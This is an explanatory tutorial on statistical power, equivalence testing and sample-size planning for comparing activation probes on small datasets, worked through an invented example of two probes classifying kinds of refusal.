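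If probe A is 80% accurate and probe B is 70% accurate, how often they disagree depends on how much their errors overlap. If A is right on every sentence that B gets right, they disagree on 10% of sentences. If their errors are independent, A alone is right on 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of sentences and B alone on 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, so they disagree on 38%.

The difference in accuracy is 10 points in both cases, but it is easier to detect when the probes mostly agree, because only discordant sentences move the difference up or down. The variance of the observed difference is (ψ − δ²) / n, so when the difference is small, the variance is nearly proportional to the share of discordant sentences.

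| Discordant sentences | Sentences needed to detect 5 points | Minimum detectable difference with 60 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 | none |
| 20% | about 625 | 16 points |
| 30% | about 940 | 19 points |
| 40% | about 1,250 | 22 points |

The first row shows that a very small dataset remains underpowered even when agreement is higher. The difference in accuracy can't exceed the share of discordant sentences, so with 10% discordance it is at most 10 points. Even if A won every discordant sentence, the exact test would need at least six of them for a significant result, and a set of 60 sentences would contain that many only 56% of the time. The mid-p test would need five, which the set would contain 73% of the time, still below 80%.

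A power calculation should state the rate it uses, because the result depends heavily on it. The researcher's own estimate is rough, since the Wilson interval for 12 out of 60 is 12% to 32%. Repeating the calculation across that range shows how much her conclusions depend on the rate. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 370 sentences at the lower end and about 1,000 at the upper end.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated agreement from the predictions of ten high-performing language models on standard tests. Their fitted formula for the share of examples on which two models are both right or both wrong is approximately

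0.41 + 0.58 × (the lower accuracy) − 0.47 × (the difference in accuracy).

For a lower accuracy of 70% and a difference of 5 points, the formula gives 79%, close to the 80% in the invented example. However, the formula comes from models that were much more accurate, and probes on two layers of the same network may agree more or less often than separately trained models do.

### Estimating power by simulation

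Formulas exist for only some tests and scores. Card and colleagues propose a procedure that works whenever a researcher can write a program to generate data like hers. For two probes and McNemar's test, it works as follows:

1. Choose the test, the significance level and the number of sentences. The researcher might choose the exact test, 0.05 and 60.
2. Assume a true difference and a rate of agreement, and convert them into probabilities. A difference of 5 points and agreement of 80% mean that A alone is right with probability 0.125, B alone with probability 0.075, and the probes agree with probability 0.80.
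3. Draw 60 imaginary sentences from these probabilities and count how many fall into each group.
4. Run the test on these counts, and record the p-value and which probe came out ahead.
5. Repeat the last two steps thousands of times. The power is the share of runs in which the p-value is at most 0.05 and the lead goes to the right probe.

In the example, the answer is the 0.08 calculated above. To find the minimum detectable difference, the researcher repeats the procedure with larger assumed differences until the power reaches 80%. She doesn't need to assume how accurate either probe is, because McNemar's test doesn't use the sentences on which the probes agree.

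Card and colleagues consider a case with 500 test examples, an expected improvement of 2 points and 90% agreement between the models, so the new model alone is right on 6% of examples and the old one alone on 4%. The power is about 0.25 and rises to nearly 0.80 with 2,000 examples. With an improvement of 4 points or 97.5% agreement, 500 examples would be enough.

The hardest step is choosing the assumptions. A separate validation set can supply them if its sentences resemble the test sentences. Card and colleagues checked this with 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. Across pairs of models, both accuracy differences and agreement rates on the validation set correlated at 0.99 with those on the test set. They then compared each submission with the best earlier one. Based on the validation results, 19 of 143 submissions had at least 80% power to detect an improvement.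 Of those 19, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test set, which is about what 80% power should produce. Only 3 of the other 124 were. However, SQuAD's test set had 8,862 examples, and a validation set of 50 sentences would give far less reliable estimates.

The same study found that even datasets much larger than most probing sets had been too small for the way researchers used them. GLUE was a leading collection of language understanding tests at the time. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement over the best model of May 2020 that each test could detect with 80% power. They compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result:

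| GLUE test | Examples | Minimum detectable difference | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 points | 3.89 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed improvement was well below what the test could reliably detect. MRPC and SST-2 have almost the same number of examples, but SST-2 could detect a smaller difference because the best model scored 97.2% on it, against 92.0% on MRPC, and more accurate models can disagree on fewer examples.

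Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the 57 claimed improvements had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. These estimates use predicted agreement and predicted improvements, because the original predictions were mostly unavailable. They roughly describe the literature in 2020 and don't show which claims were wrong.

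### The limit on very small classes

For a single small class, a test may be unable to give a significant result whatever the probes do. The most uneven split of d discordant sentences gives all of them to one probe. The exact two-sided p-value is then

2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1 − d).

If all the discordant sentences go the same way, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0625 with five sentences and 0.031 with six, so the exact test can't reach 0.05 with five or fewer. If one of the six goes the other way, the p-value rises to 0.22. When all go the same way, the mid-p value is half the exact one, so it can reach significance with five sentences but not four.

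The asymptotic test gives p = 0.046 for a 4–0 split, which counts as significant, although a fair coin lands the same way four times in a row 12.5% of the time. Fagerland and colleagues found that the test's overall false-positive rate was close to 5% because they averaged over all the numbers of discordant pairs that a design could produce, including those too small to give a significant result. For a class with four discordant sentences, a p-value of 0.046 is much too low.

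Among the 8 changes of subject, A gets 6 right and B 4. The discordant sentences must therefore split 2–0, 3–1 or 4–2, and the exact p-value is at least 0.5 in every case. The researcher could have seen before running the test that a significant difference between the layers on this class was almost impossible. If 20% of sentences are discordant, a class of 8 has 1.6 on average, and the chance of getting the six or more needed for significance is about 1 in 800.

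At that rate, a class needs 30 sentences before we can expect six discordant ones, and all six would still have to favour the same probe. Splitting an overall comparison by class can therefore produce five percentages that look informative even though none of the comparisons has a realistic chance of reaching significance.

### Why AUC depends on the smaller class

AUC doesn't solve the shortage of positive sentences, even though it compares each one with every negative sentence. Each of the 8 changes of subject appears in 52 of the 416 pairs, so one unusual change of subject affects all 52.

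The standard deviation of an uninformative probe's AUC depends on the sizes of both classes. For classes of n₁ and n₂ sentences, it is σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)). As n₂ grows, σ₀ approaches 1 / √(12 n₁), which depends only on the size of the smaller class. With 8 positive sentences, σ₀ can't fall below 0.102, however many negatives the researcher adds.

Hai and Li turn this into a condition for power. In a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, an AUC is significant if it is at least 1.645σ₀ above 0.5. For 80% power, the true AUC has to be another 0.842σ₀ higher, so that chance errors take the observed value below the threshold only 20% of the time. The true AUC must therefore be about 0.5 + 2.49σ₀:

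| Positive sentences | Negative sentences | σ₀ | True AUC needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.132 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 52 | 0.111 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 104 | 0.106 | 0.76 |
| 8 | unlimited | 0.102 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 52 | 0.083 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.075 | 0.69 |

Doubling the negatives from 52 to 104 lowers the required AUC by only about 0.01, while adding 8 positives lowers it by nearly 0.07. Equal classes give the most power when the total is fixed at 60.

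The calculation treats the observed AUC as normally distributed and assumes that its spread is the same when the true AUC is above 0.5 as when it is 0.5. In practice, the spread usually shrinks as the true AUC rises. A common variance formula that allows for this lowers the smallest detectable AUC from 0.83 to about 0.80 for 10 and 10 sentences, and from 0.69 to 0.68 for 30 and 30. For 8 and 52, it stays at about 0.77. The simpler calculation therefore slightly overstates the smallest detectable AUC for the smallest datasets.

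Cross-validation raises the required AUC because it widens the null distribution. If the largest widening that Hai and Li measured, 1.31 times σ₀, also applied to 8 and 52 sentences, the required AUC would rise to about 0.86. They tested only datasets of 100 or more sentences, so the true figure could differ.

These thresholds are for comparing one probe with chance. Comparing two probes' AUCs on the same sentences needs its own test and power calculation, because the comparison also depends on how strongly the probes' scores are correlated.

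A dataset can also have large classes but few informative sentences. The mixed datasets of Hai and Li, in which many sentences have random labels, are an example. Suppose that a share α of the sentences is informative, and that the probe separates these perfectly and places the others in between. It then ranks a pair correctly whenever at least one of the two sentences is informative, and guesses when neither is. This gives an AUC of

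1 − (1 − α)² / 2.

With 150 sentences per class, σ₀ is 0.033 and the AUC needed for 80% power is 0.583. The best possible probe reaches that AUC only if about 9% of the sentences, or 26 out of 300, are informative. In tests on artificial data, Hai and Li found that trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the predicted share of informative sentences to reach 50% power, because they also had to learn the pattern from those few sentences.

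### What macro-averaging does

Ordinary accuracy gives every sentence the same weight, so large classes dominate it. Macro-averaging calculates a score for each class and takes the unweighted mean. This makes sense if the question is about all the classes equally, but it gives more weight to the scores for small classes, which are the least certain.

In the invented dataset, each sentence counts for 1.7 points of ordinary accuracy, whatever its class. In the macro-average over five classes, each of the 20 plain refusals counts for 1/(5 × 20), or 1 point, and each of the 8 changes of subject counts for 1/(5 × 8), or 2.5 points. A's two-sentence advantage on changes of subject therefore adds 5 points, the researcher's full difference of interest, to its macro-averaged lead.

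With K classes, pₖ for the true accuracy on class k and nₖ for its size, the variance of macro-averaged accuracy is

(1/K²) × Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ.

If the true accuracy is 80% on every class, the two classes of 8 contribute 53% of this variance, although they contain only 27% of the sentences. The loss of precision is modest, because the macro-average is about as precise as ordinary accuracy on 53 sentences. The loss would be much larger if one class were tiny. With 2 changes of subject instead of 8, the dataset would have 54 sentences, but those 2 would contribute 59% of the variance, and the macro-average would be only as precise as ordinary accuracy on about 30 sentences.

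Many probing studies report macro-averaged F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score of a class combines precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct) and recall (the share of the class that the probe finds). F1 isn't an average over sentences, so neither McNemar's test nor the variance formula applies. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for the F1 score of a single class were too narrow in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval based on the counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

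To compare two probes' F1 scores, Card and colleagues suggest a randomization test. It swaps the probes' predictions on about half the sentences, chosen at random, recalculates the difference in F1, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these differences at least as large as the observed one. To calculate power, the researcher assumes how common each class is and how often each combination of predictions occurs within it, generates many datasets from those assumptions, and runs the test on each. With five classes, she needs separate assumptions for each, and 8 sentences give her very little basis for them.

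## Planning how many sentences to collect

By the formula above, the researcher in the invented example needs about 625 independent test sentences for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Adding more test sentences would make the probe's score more precise. She also needs sentences to train the probe, and having more of these usually makes it better. In 2022, Zhu and colleagues proposed a method for planning both numbers from a small pilot study.

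### Planning from a pilot gap

The researcher runs both probing configurations on the pilot data and calculates the difference between their accuracies, R₁ − R₂. She then needs a generalization bound, a theorem that limits how far a trained classifier's accuracy is likely to be from the accuracy of the best classifier of its kind. If each probe's accuracy is within (R₁ − R₂)/2 of the best its configuration allows, the higher-scoring configuration is the better one.

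For |F| possible classifiers, n training sentences and a probability δ that the bound fails, the bound on accuracy is

√(2 ln(2|F| / δ) / n).

Setting this equal to half the gap and solving for n gives

n = 8 ln(2|F| / δ) / (R₁ − R₂)².

Zhu and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁸. They make the validation and test sets each a quarter the size of the training set, so a training set of n sentences requires a dataset of 1.5n sentences.

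They tried the method on subsets of a large probing suite and used simulation to estimate the sample size at which McNemar's test reached 80% power. They compared BERT with a copy they had corrupted by training it briefly on scrambled sentences, and with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They also compared a linear probe with a small neural network on the same BERT vectors.

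| Comparison | Task | Test sentences that gave enough power | Matching training sentences | Recommended training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and corrupted BERT | Swapped words | 256 | 1,024 | 17,331 to 49,647 |
| Linear and neural probe | Sentence length | 3,072 | 12,288 | 40,001 to 148,437 |
| BERT and GloVe | Tense | 4,096 (1,024 were too few) | 16,384 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 |
| Linear and neural probe | Swapped words | More than 16,384 | More than 65,536 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 |

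In the first three comparisons, every recommended training size was large enough, which the paper counts as a success, although any huge number would pass that check. For BERT and GloVe, the recommendations were 10 to 280 times the training size that had already proved sufficient.

The recommendations also varied by a factor of 29, depending on the pilot. The pilot gaps ranged from 0.9 to 4.9 points, and the formula divides by the square of the gap. A bigger pilot didn't reliably help. The recommendation of 4.6 million came from a pilot with 4,096 test sentences, while one with 64 test sentences led to about 325,000. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to probes that failed to train properly. That is plausible, because 4,096 test sentences could reliably detect a steady gap of 0.9 points only if the probes disagreed on no more than about 4% of sentences. Some runs probably had gaps much larger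 than the average.

A pilot can also mislead because the true gap changes with the amount of training data. When Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with InferSent, another sentence encoder, on sentence length, the gap grew from 6.5 points in the smallest pilot to 19.6 in the largest. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) scored seven encoders on nine English tasks with training sets of 2,000 to 100,000 sentences, then correlated the encoders' scores at one training size with their scores at another. The average correlation was above 0.8 for three types of probe but only about 0.6 for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a correlation of about 0.2 for the least similar pair of sizes. These correlations are rough because they come from only seven encoders, but they suggest that a small pilot may not rank encoders as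 a large study would.

If two probes perform equally well, the method still gives a number of sentences to collect, based on a chance gap in the pilot. Zhu and colleagues call such a comparison collapsed and suggest repeating the pilot to detect it. They classify the last row of the table as collapsed, although low power alone can't show that two probes are equal.

### The mistake in the bound

The formula also uses the wrong value for |F|, the number of possible probes. A linear probe on D-dimensional vectors has D + 1 weights, and each weight can take 2³² values if it is stored in 32 bits. Zhu and colleagues multiply these numbers to get 2³² × (D + 1) possible probes. But every value of one weight can occur with every value of the others, so the correct number is (2³²)^(D + 1).

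The paper's numerical example has D = 4,096 and n = 65,536. With the paper's count, ln(2|F| / δ) is about 50 and the bound is 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. With the correct count, the logarithm is about 90,900 and the bound is

√(2 × 90,900 / 65,536) ≈ 1.7.

Two accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out. For BERT's 768 dimensions, the correction multiplies every recommendation by about 356. The smallest recommendation for BERT and GloVe would rise from 158,315 to about 56 million training sentences. The ACL Anthology, which hosts the paper by Zhu and colleagues, lists no revision or erratum.

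The corrected bound is valid but far too conservative, because it must hold for every possible setting of the weights, even those that training is unlikely to produce. The bound also ignores chance error in the test set. The method sets the test set's size as a fixed ratio to the training set's, even though the test set largely determines whether McNemar's test can detect a difference.

The mistake doesn't affect the power simulations, because they don't depend on the bound. A few hundred test sentences were enough to detect the gap of roughly 9 to 15 points between BERT and its corrupted copy, but detecting differences of a few points took thousands. When Zhu and colleagues added random noise to GloVe vectors, 1,024 test sentences were enough to distinguish the noisy vectors from the originals at a noise variance of 0.1. At a variance of 0.03, it took up to 16,384. Because the training sets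 grew along with the test sets, these results don't show how much each contributed. The simulations also count every significant result, apparently including any that favour the wrong probe.

### Planning from a difference of interest

If the researcher treated her 60 sentences as a pilot and planned to detect A's observed lead of 10 points, she would need about 155 test sentences by the formula for McNemar's test. Her 12 discordant sentences split 9 to 3. If two of them had gone the other way, she would have planned for about 1,400 sentences after a 7 to 5 split, or 54 after an 11 to 1 split.

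Her difference of interest, 5 points, doesn't depend on which sentences were in the pilot. If she collected 155 sentences instead of 625 and the true difference was 5 points, her power would be only about 28%. But if she plans for 5 points, she may collect more sentences than she needs. If A's true lead is 10 points, about 470 of the 625 are unnecessary.

A pilot is still useful for estimating how often the probes disagree, how similar the results are within a template, and how many draft sentences human checkers reject. These estimates are uncertain too, so it is sensible to plan for the less favourable end of their range.

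### How much training data a probe needs

For the training set, a learning curve is more informative than a bound. It shows how a probe's score on a fixed test set changes as the number of training examples grows. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured these curves for three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Language models wrote the training conversations, and the 14 test sets contained 6,462 conversations in total. When the models' prompts described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, cutting the training data from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUC by at most 0.02 for high-stakes situations and 0.06 for harmful replies. For instruction following, the same cut lowered AUC by 0.08 to 0.21, depending on which model wrote the examples.

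The explanation lies in how well one kind of example prepares a probe for another. For a single kind of conversation, such as medical dialogues, a typical probe made half of its eventual improvement with 7 to 11 generated examples of that kind, whatever the concept. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation reached an AUC of 0.98 on the other kinds, but the figure for instruction following was only 0.80. Checkervarty therefore suggests multiplying the number needed for one kind by

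R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where K is the number of kinds and T the AUC on kinds the probe wasn't trained on. If transfer is perfect (T = 1), R is 1. If it is at chance (T = 0.5), R equals K, and every kind needs its own full set. For instruction following, with six kinds, real examples had a T of 0.59. The formula gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. With generated examples it gives 3, although the measured value was about 5. That is accurate enough for a rough budget, but the evidence comes from three concepts and mostly from one type of probe.

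Some probes can learn from even fewer examples of a rare class. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty with 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty. The extra negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007. The gain didn't clearly carry over to text-message spam, where AUC rose by 0.012 but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3 percentage points. These averages cover only the five types of probe with the highest AUC, so they may overstate the benefit.

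Extra negatives therefore help more in training than in testing, where the size of the smaller class limits how precisely a probe's performance can be estimated. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a balanced test set with held-out positives, so they could show that their probes worked. A researcher with 8 changes of subject might train a good probe on 4 of them, but the other 4 would be too few to show that it was good.

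A more elaborate probe is unlikely to make up for missing data. One candidate uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Because people can often interpret these features, a probe that uses a few of them might learn a concept from fewer examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 two-class datasets, with 2 to 1,024 training examples and with positives making up 5% to 95% of the data.

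For each of 113 datasets, researchers chose the best method on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data, once with sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. Adding these probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any training size or class ratio, even though they were chosen for up to 40 datasets. If 5% of examples are positive, a test set of 100 has only five positives, so a result from one dataset could easily be luck. The average over all 113 is much stronger evidence.

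Earlier work had reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of baseline could produce a similar apparent advantage. When the sparse-autoencoder probe could use every token and the ordinary probe only the last one, the sparse-autoencoder probe won on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use every token too.

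### When sentences are scarce

The easiest way for the researcher to reduce the number of sentences she needs is to test both probes on the same ones, as she already does. If their true accuracies are 75% and 70%, detecting the difference would take about 625 sentences with a shared test set, but about 1,250 per probe, or 2,500 in total, with separate sets. Pairing takes only a little extra computing, but it doesn't work for comparisons between tasks. As Zhu and colleagues note, McNemar's test can't compare a probe for tense with a probe for sentence length, because the results don't come in pairs.

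If she can write some new material, new requests are usually worth more than further replies to the old ones. With five replies per request and a correlation of 0.5 between the results for replies to the same request, 625 independent observations take 1,875 replies to 375 requests. With two replies per request, about 940 replies to 470 requests are enough. A new request takes longer to write, though. If it takes c times as long as a reply, and ρ is the correlation, the most economical number of replies per request is

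√(c(1 − ρ) / ρ).

For c = 4 and ρ = 0.5, this is 2. With so few, no request can appear with all five kinds of refusal, so she has to vary which kinds occur together to keep the topic from predicting the label.

*PRISM (2026)*, a study of language models that use external tools, shows that collecting many responses from the same few scenarios may add little information. Each model produced 2,560 validation responses from only 16 scenarios. For one model, always predicting the more common class gave 99.92% accuracy, so the rare class made up 0.08% of the weighted data, equivalent to about two responses. The probe's accuracy was 93.83%, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, was 96.91%. Together, these figures imply that the probe classified every rare example correctly, but half of the balanced score depends on a handful of examples, all from one family of scenarios.

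Merging small classes can make them usable without new sentences. The researcher could combine excuses, delays, counter-offers and changes of subject into one class of 40 indirect refusals. At 20% disagreement, that class would have about 8 discordant sentences, compared with 1.6 for changes of subject alone. For a probe that separates indirect from plain refusals, the true AUC needed for 80% power against chance would be about 0.70, compared with 0.77 for changes of subject against everything else. However, she could no longer draw conclusions about the separate kinds of indirect refusal. A linear probe may also struggle with a merged class if its members have little in common in the activations. She should choose how to merge the classes before seeing any results, because there are 50 ways to merge five classes into two, three or four groups, and some may favour A by luck.

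A hierarchical model keeps the classes separate but lets them share information. It assumes that A's true leads in the five classes vary around a common average, and it pulls each observed lead towards that average. The weight on a class's own data is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true leads across classes and s the standard error of the lead in that class. A leads by 25 points on changes of subject and by 10 points overall. With 8 sentences and 20% disagreement, s is about 16 points. If τ is 5 points, w is 0.09 and the estimate for changes of subject drops from 25 points to about 11. If τ is 15 points, w is 0.47 and the estimate is 17. The model prevents two lucky sentences from producing a spectacular result, but it would also hide much of a real advantage in one unusual class. Five classes contain little information about τ, so the answer depends heavily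 on what the researcher assumes about it. She should report the estimates for several values.

Language models can easily write additional sentences, but it is safer to add them to the training set than to the test set. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write new spam from 1 to 10 real examples. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of positives this way worked best. It raised AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Averaged over all 13 types, tripling worked best. Ten or twenty times as many positives generally made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the generator's style. The software rejected exact duplicates, but human reviewers found some very similar messages.

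Checkervarty's results suggest that generating more examples can't fully replace collecting real ones. Probes trained on real conversations of the same kind as the test set reached an AUC of at least 0.99, while those trained on generated ones levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Adding more generated examples of the same kind didn't close the gap. Generated sentences would also be a problem in a test set, because a precise score on them could still be wrong for sentences that people write. If the researcher trains on generated sentences, she can reserve more of her own for testing, but she then has to exclude from training any generated sentence whose original is in the test set.

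She can also ask a narrower question, such as whether each layer beats the baseline, which her 60 sentences are already enough to answer. Or she could restrict the study to requests between neighbours. If the probes disagree less often there, she would need fewer sentences to detect the same difference. The result would apply only to neighbours, and that restriction can matter. Checkervarty's probes for instruction following had an AUC of only 0.59 when trained on one kind of real conversation and tested on the others.

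## What a null result from a small probing study shows

The test on probes A and B gave a p-value of 0.15. The researcher could report that she found no difference between the layers, that any difference is too small to matter, or that her data are inconclusive. Reporting that she found no difference would describe only the outcome of the test. To claim that any difference between the layers is too small to matter, she would need an interval that excludes every difference of 5 points or more. Her interval runs from −1 to 21 points, which includes both zero and differences that would matter, so her result is inconclusive.

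In medicine, "absence of evidence" means an inconclusive result, and "evidence of absence" means good grounds for thinking that an effect is missing or negligible. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* points out that even a correct verdict of "inconclusive" can lead researchers to waste effort looking for an effect that doesn't exist.

Many researchers treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles, almost all of which had only a nonsignificant test to support the claim. *How to embrace variation and accept uncertainty in linguistic and psycholinguistic data* (2021) describes the same problem in linguistics and adds that null results from weak studies remain inconclusive even when they recur. The researcher's exact test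 has a power of 0.08 to detect a 5-point difference. If five teams each tested 60 new sentences and the true difference was 5 points, all five would get a null result about two thirds of the time. Pooling their data would be more useful than counting their null results, since 300 sentences would narrow the interval to about 5 points either way.

### Testing for equivalence

No test can show that two layers are exactly equal, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but a test can show that the difference is smaller than a stated bound. Lakens describes the simplest method, two one-sided tests, which comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. For probes A and B, it works as follows:

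1. Choose the bounds before seeing the results. The researcher's difference of interest gives −5 and +5 points.
2. Test the hypothesis that A trails by 5 points or more. A's observed lead of 10 points is 15 points above that bound, or 2.67 standard errors of 5.6 points each, so p is 0.004.
3. Test the hypothesis that A leads by 5 points or more. To reject it, she would need a lead at least 1.645 standard errors below 5 points. The observed lead is 0.89 standard errors above 5 points, so p is 0.81.
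4. Conclude that the layers are equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05. The larger one is 0.81, so she can't.

A shortcut is to check whether the 90% interval lies entirely between the bounds. The level is 90% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error on its own side. A's 90% interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. It excludes zero, but that doesn't make the lead significant in the two-sided test the researcher planned.

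Combining the equivalence test with the ordinary test gives four possible outcomes:

| | 90% interval within ±5 points | 90% interval extends beyond ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| **95% interval excludes 0** | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter | There is a difference, and it may matter |
| **95% interval includes 0** | Any difference is too small to matter | Inconclusive |

A large sample can make a negligible difference statistically significant. With 5,000 independent sentences, 20% disagreement and an observed lead of 2 points, the 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 3.2 points.

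The researcher learned from step 2 that B's layer probably doesn't lead by 5 points or more. Even this depends on her sentences being independent. If her templates reduce the effective sample size to 20, the p-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.06.

Her dataset was almost certainly too small to show equivalence within 5 points. Even if the 12 sentences on which the probes disagreed had split 6 to 6, the 90% interval would have extended 9.5 points either side of zero. If the layers are truly equal and the probes disagree on 20% of sentences, she would need about 685 sentences for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If A's true lead is 2 points, she would need about 1,370, because that lead is closer to the 5-point bound.

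Lakens gives an example where the method works. One study had found that people who saw organic food made harsher moral judgements. A replication with 184 people found almost identical averages in the two groups, 5.25 and 5.22 on a 7-point scale. The replication team set the bounds at 0.384 scale points, the effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Both one-sided tests were significant, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004, so the data excluded an effect of that size.

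When nobody knows what size of difference would matter, Lakens suggests setting the equivalence bound at the smallest difference the study has enough power to detect. For the researcher's 60 sentences, that bound is 16 points. A 6 to 6 split would then have counted as equivalence, even though it would not have ruled out a 9-point difference. A small study that uses this rule should state its bound wherever it claims equivalence.

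### Why power calculated from the results doesn't help

In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) show why it is a mistake to interpret a null result by calculating the study's power after the fact from the observed difference. Some researchers do this because they think a null result proves little if power was low but supports the null hypothesis if power was high. Colegrave and Ruxton (2003) describe this as the common view among biologists, and Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended such calculations.

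Let z be the observed difference divided by its standard error. In a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, the power to detect a true difference equal to the observed one is approximately

Φ(z − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. The p-value also depends only on z, so each p-value has exactly one observed power. A p-value of 0.05 always gives about 0.50, 0.15 gives about 0.30, and 0.50 gives about 0.10. In this test a nonsignificant result therefore never comes with high observed power.

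Using the minimum detectable difference to interpret a null result leads to a paradox. Suppose the researcher's probes had disagreed on only 8 sentences and A had won 7 of them. A's lead would still be 10 points, but the lower rate of disagreement would reduce the minimum detectable difference from 16 points to about 13. By the reasoning above, her null result would now be stronger evidence that the layers are equal, even though the p-value would have fallen from 0.15 to 0.07, which is stronger evidence that they differ.

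A null result doesn't necessarily rule out a difference that the study had high power to detect. Hoenig and Heisey give the example of an observed mean of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255. The result is just short of significance, and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The study had a power of 0.974 to detect a true mean of 4, yet 4 is inside the interval.

"The Abuse of Power" by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests instead of the detectable difference. In a note on the paper, vgherard (2024) defends the detectable difference as a decent rough guide to uncertainty, but agrees that a confidence interval is a better one. The power of 0.08 for a 5-point difference is still worth reporting as a description of the design, because it shows that a null result was likely whether or not the layers differed by 5 points.

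Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) accepts the criticism of observed power for a single nonsignificant result but denies that power loses its meaning once a study is over. It argues that researchers who plan a new study from an observed effect rely on the same uncertain number. In its example, the observed effect implies a power of 65%, but the ends of its confidence interval imply 6% and 99%. This is a good argument against planning from a pilot's observed gap, but it doesn't make observed power more useful for interpreting p = 0.15.

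### How much signal a probe can miss

A probe can also give a null result by failing to beat chance. Hai and Li imagine an auditor who has to certify that a language model doesn't encode gender stereotypes. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", her probe reaches an AUC of 1.0. With the same model, it reaches 0.70 on more realistic text, in which about 30% of the sentences mention gender, and 0.55 on 100 sentences with even fewer mentions.

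Hai and Li explain the three scores with two quantities. The first is α, which they call purity, the fraction of sentences that carry a marker of the label, such as "he" or "she". The second is s, the distance between the two classes of marked sentences, measured in units of the spread within each class (the Mahalanobis distance). They assume that the marked sentences form two Gaussian clusters and that the unmarked sentences form a third cluster halfway between them.

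The best linear probe then gives scores with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster. The average score is s/2 for marked positive sentences, −s/2 for marked negative ones and 0 for unmarked ones. AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative sentence, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2. There are three kinds of pair:

- Both sentences are marked, with probability α². Their average scores differ by s, so the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2).
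- One sentence is marked, with probability 2α(1 − α). The averages differ by s/2, and the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)).
- Neither is marked, with probability (1 − α)². The probe can only guess.

Adding these up gives the purity law, the highest AUC that any probe can expect:

AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

When s is very large, both Φ terms are close to 1, so with 30% of sentences marked, the limit is 0.755, however clearly the model represents gender. Under the same assumptions, nonlinear probes can't exceed this limit, because the unmarked sentences contain no information about gender.

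The detection threshold follows from comparing this limit with chance variation. If α is small, the terms in α² hardly matter. If s is also small, Φ(x) is about 0.5 + x/√(2π), and the law simplifies to

AUC − 0.5 ≈ αs / (2√π).

With n test sentences in two equal classes, the AUC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). To be detectable, the true AUC must exceed 0.5 by (z₁ + z₂) of these standard deviations, where z₁ sets the significance level (1.645 for a one-sided test at 0.05) and z₂ the power (0.84 for 80%). Solving for α gives the smallest detectable fraction of marked sentences:

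α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂) / (s√n).

For s = 1 and 300 test sentences, the short formula gives an α* of about 0.29, close to the full law's 0.31. But the formula is much too optimistic when s is large, because a probe can't rank more than 100% of pairs correctly. Above an s of about 6, further separation no longer lowers the threshold. For s = 8.3 and 300 sentences, the short formula gives 3.5%, while the full law gives about 9%. Hai and Li's measurements on their template sentences all have an s of about 8.3 or more, so only the full law is safe to use for data like theirs.

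### The auditor's 100 sentences

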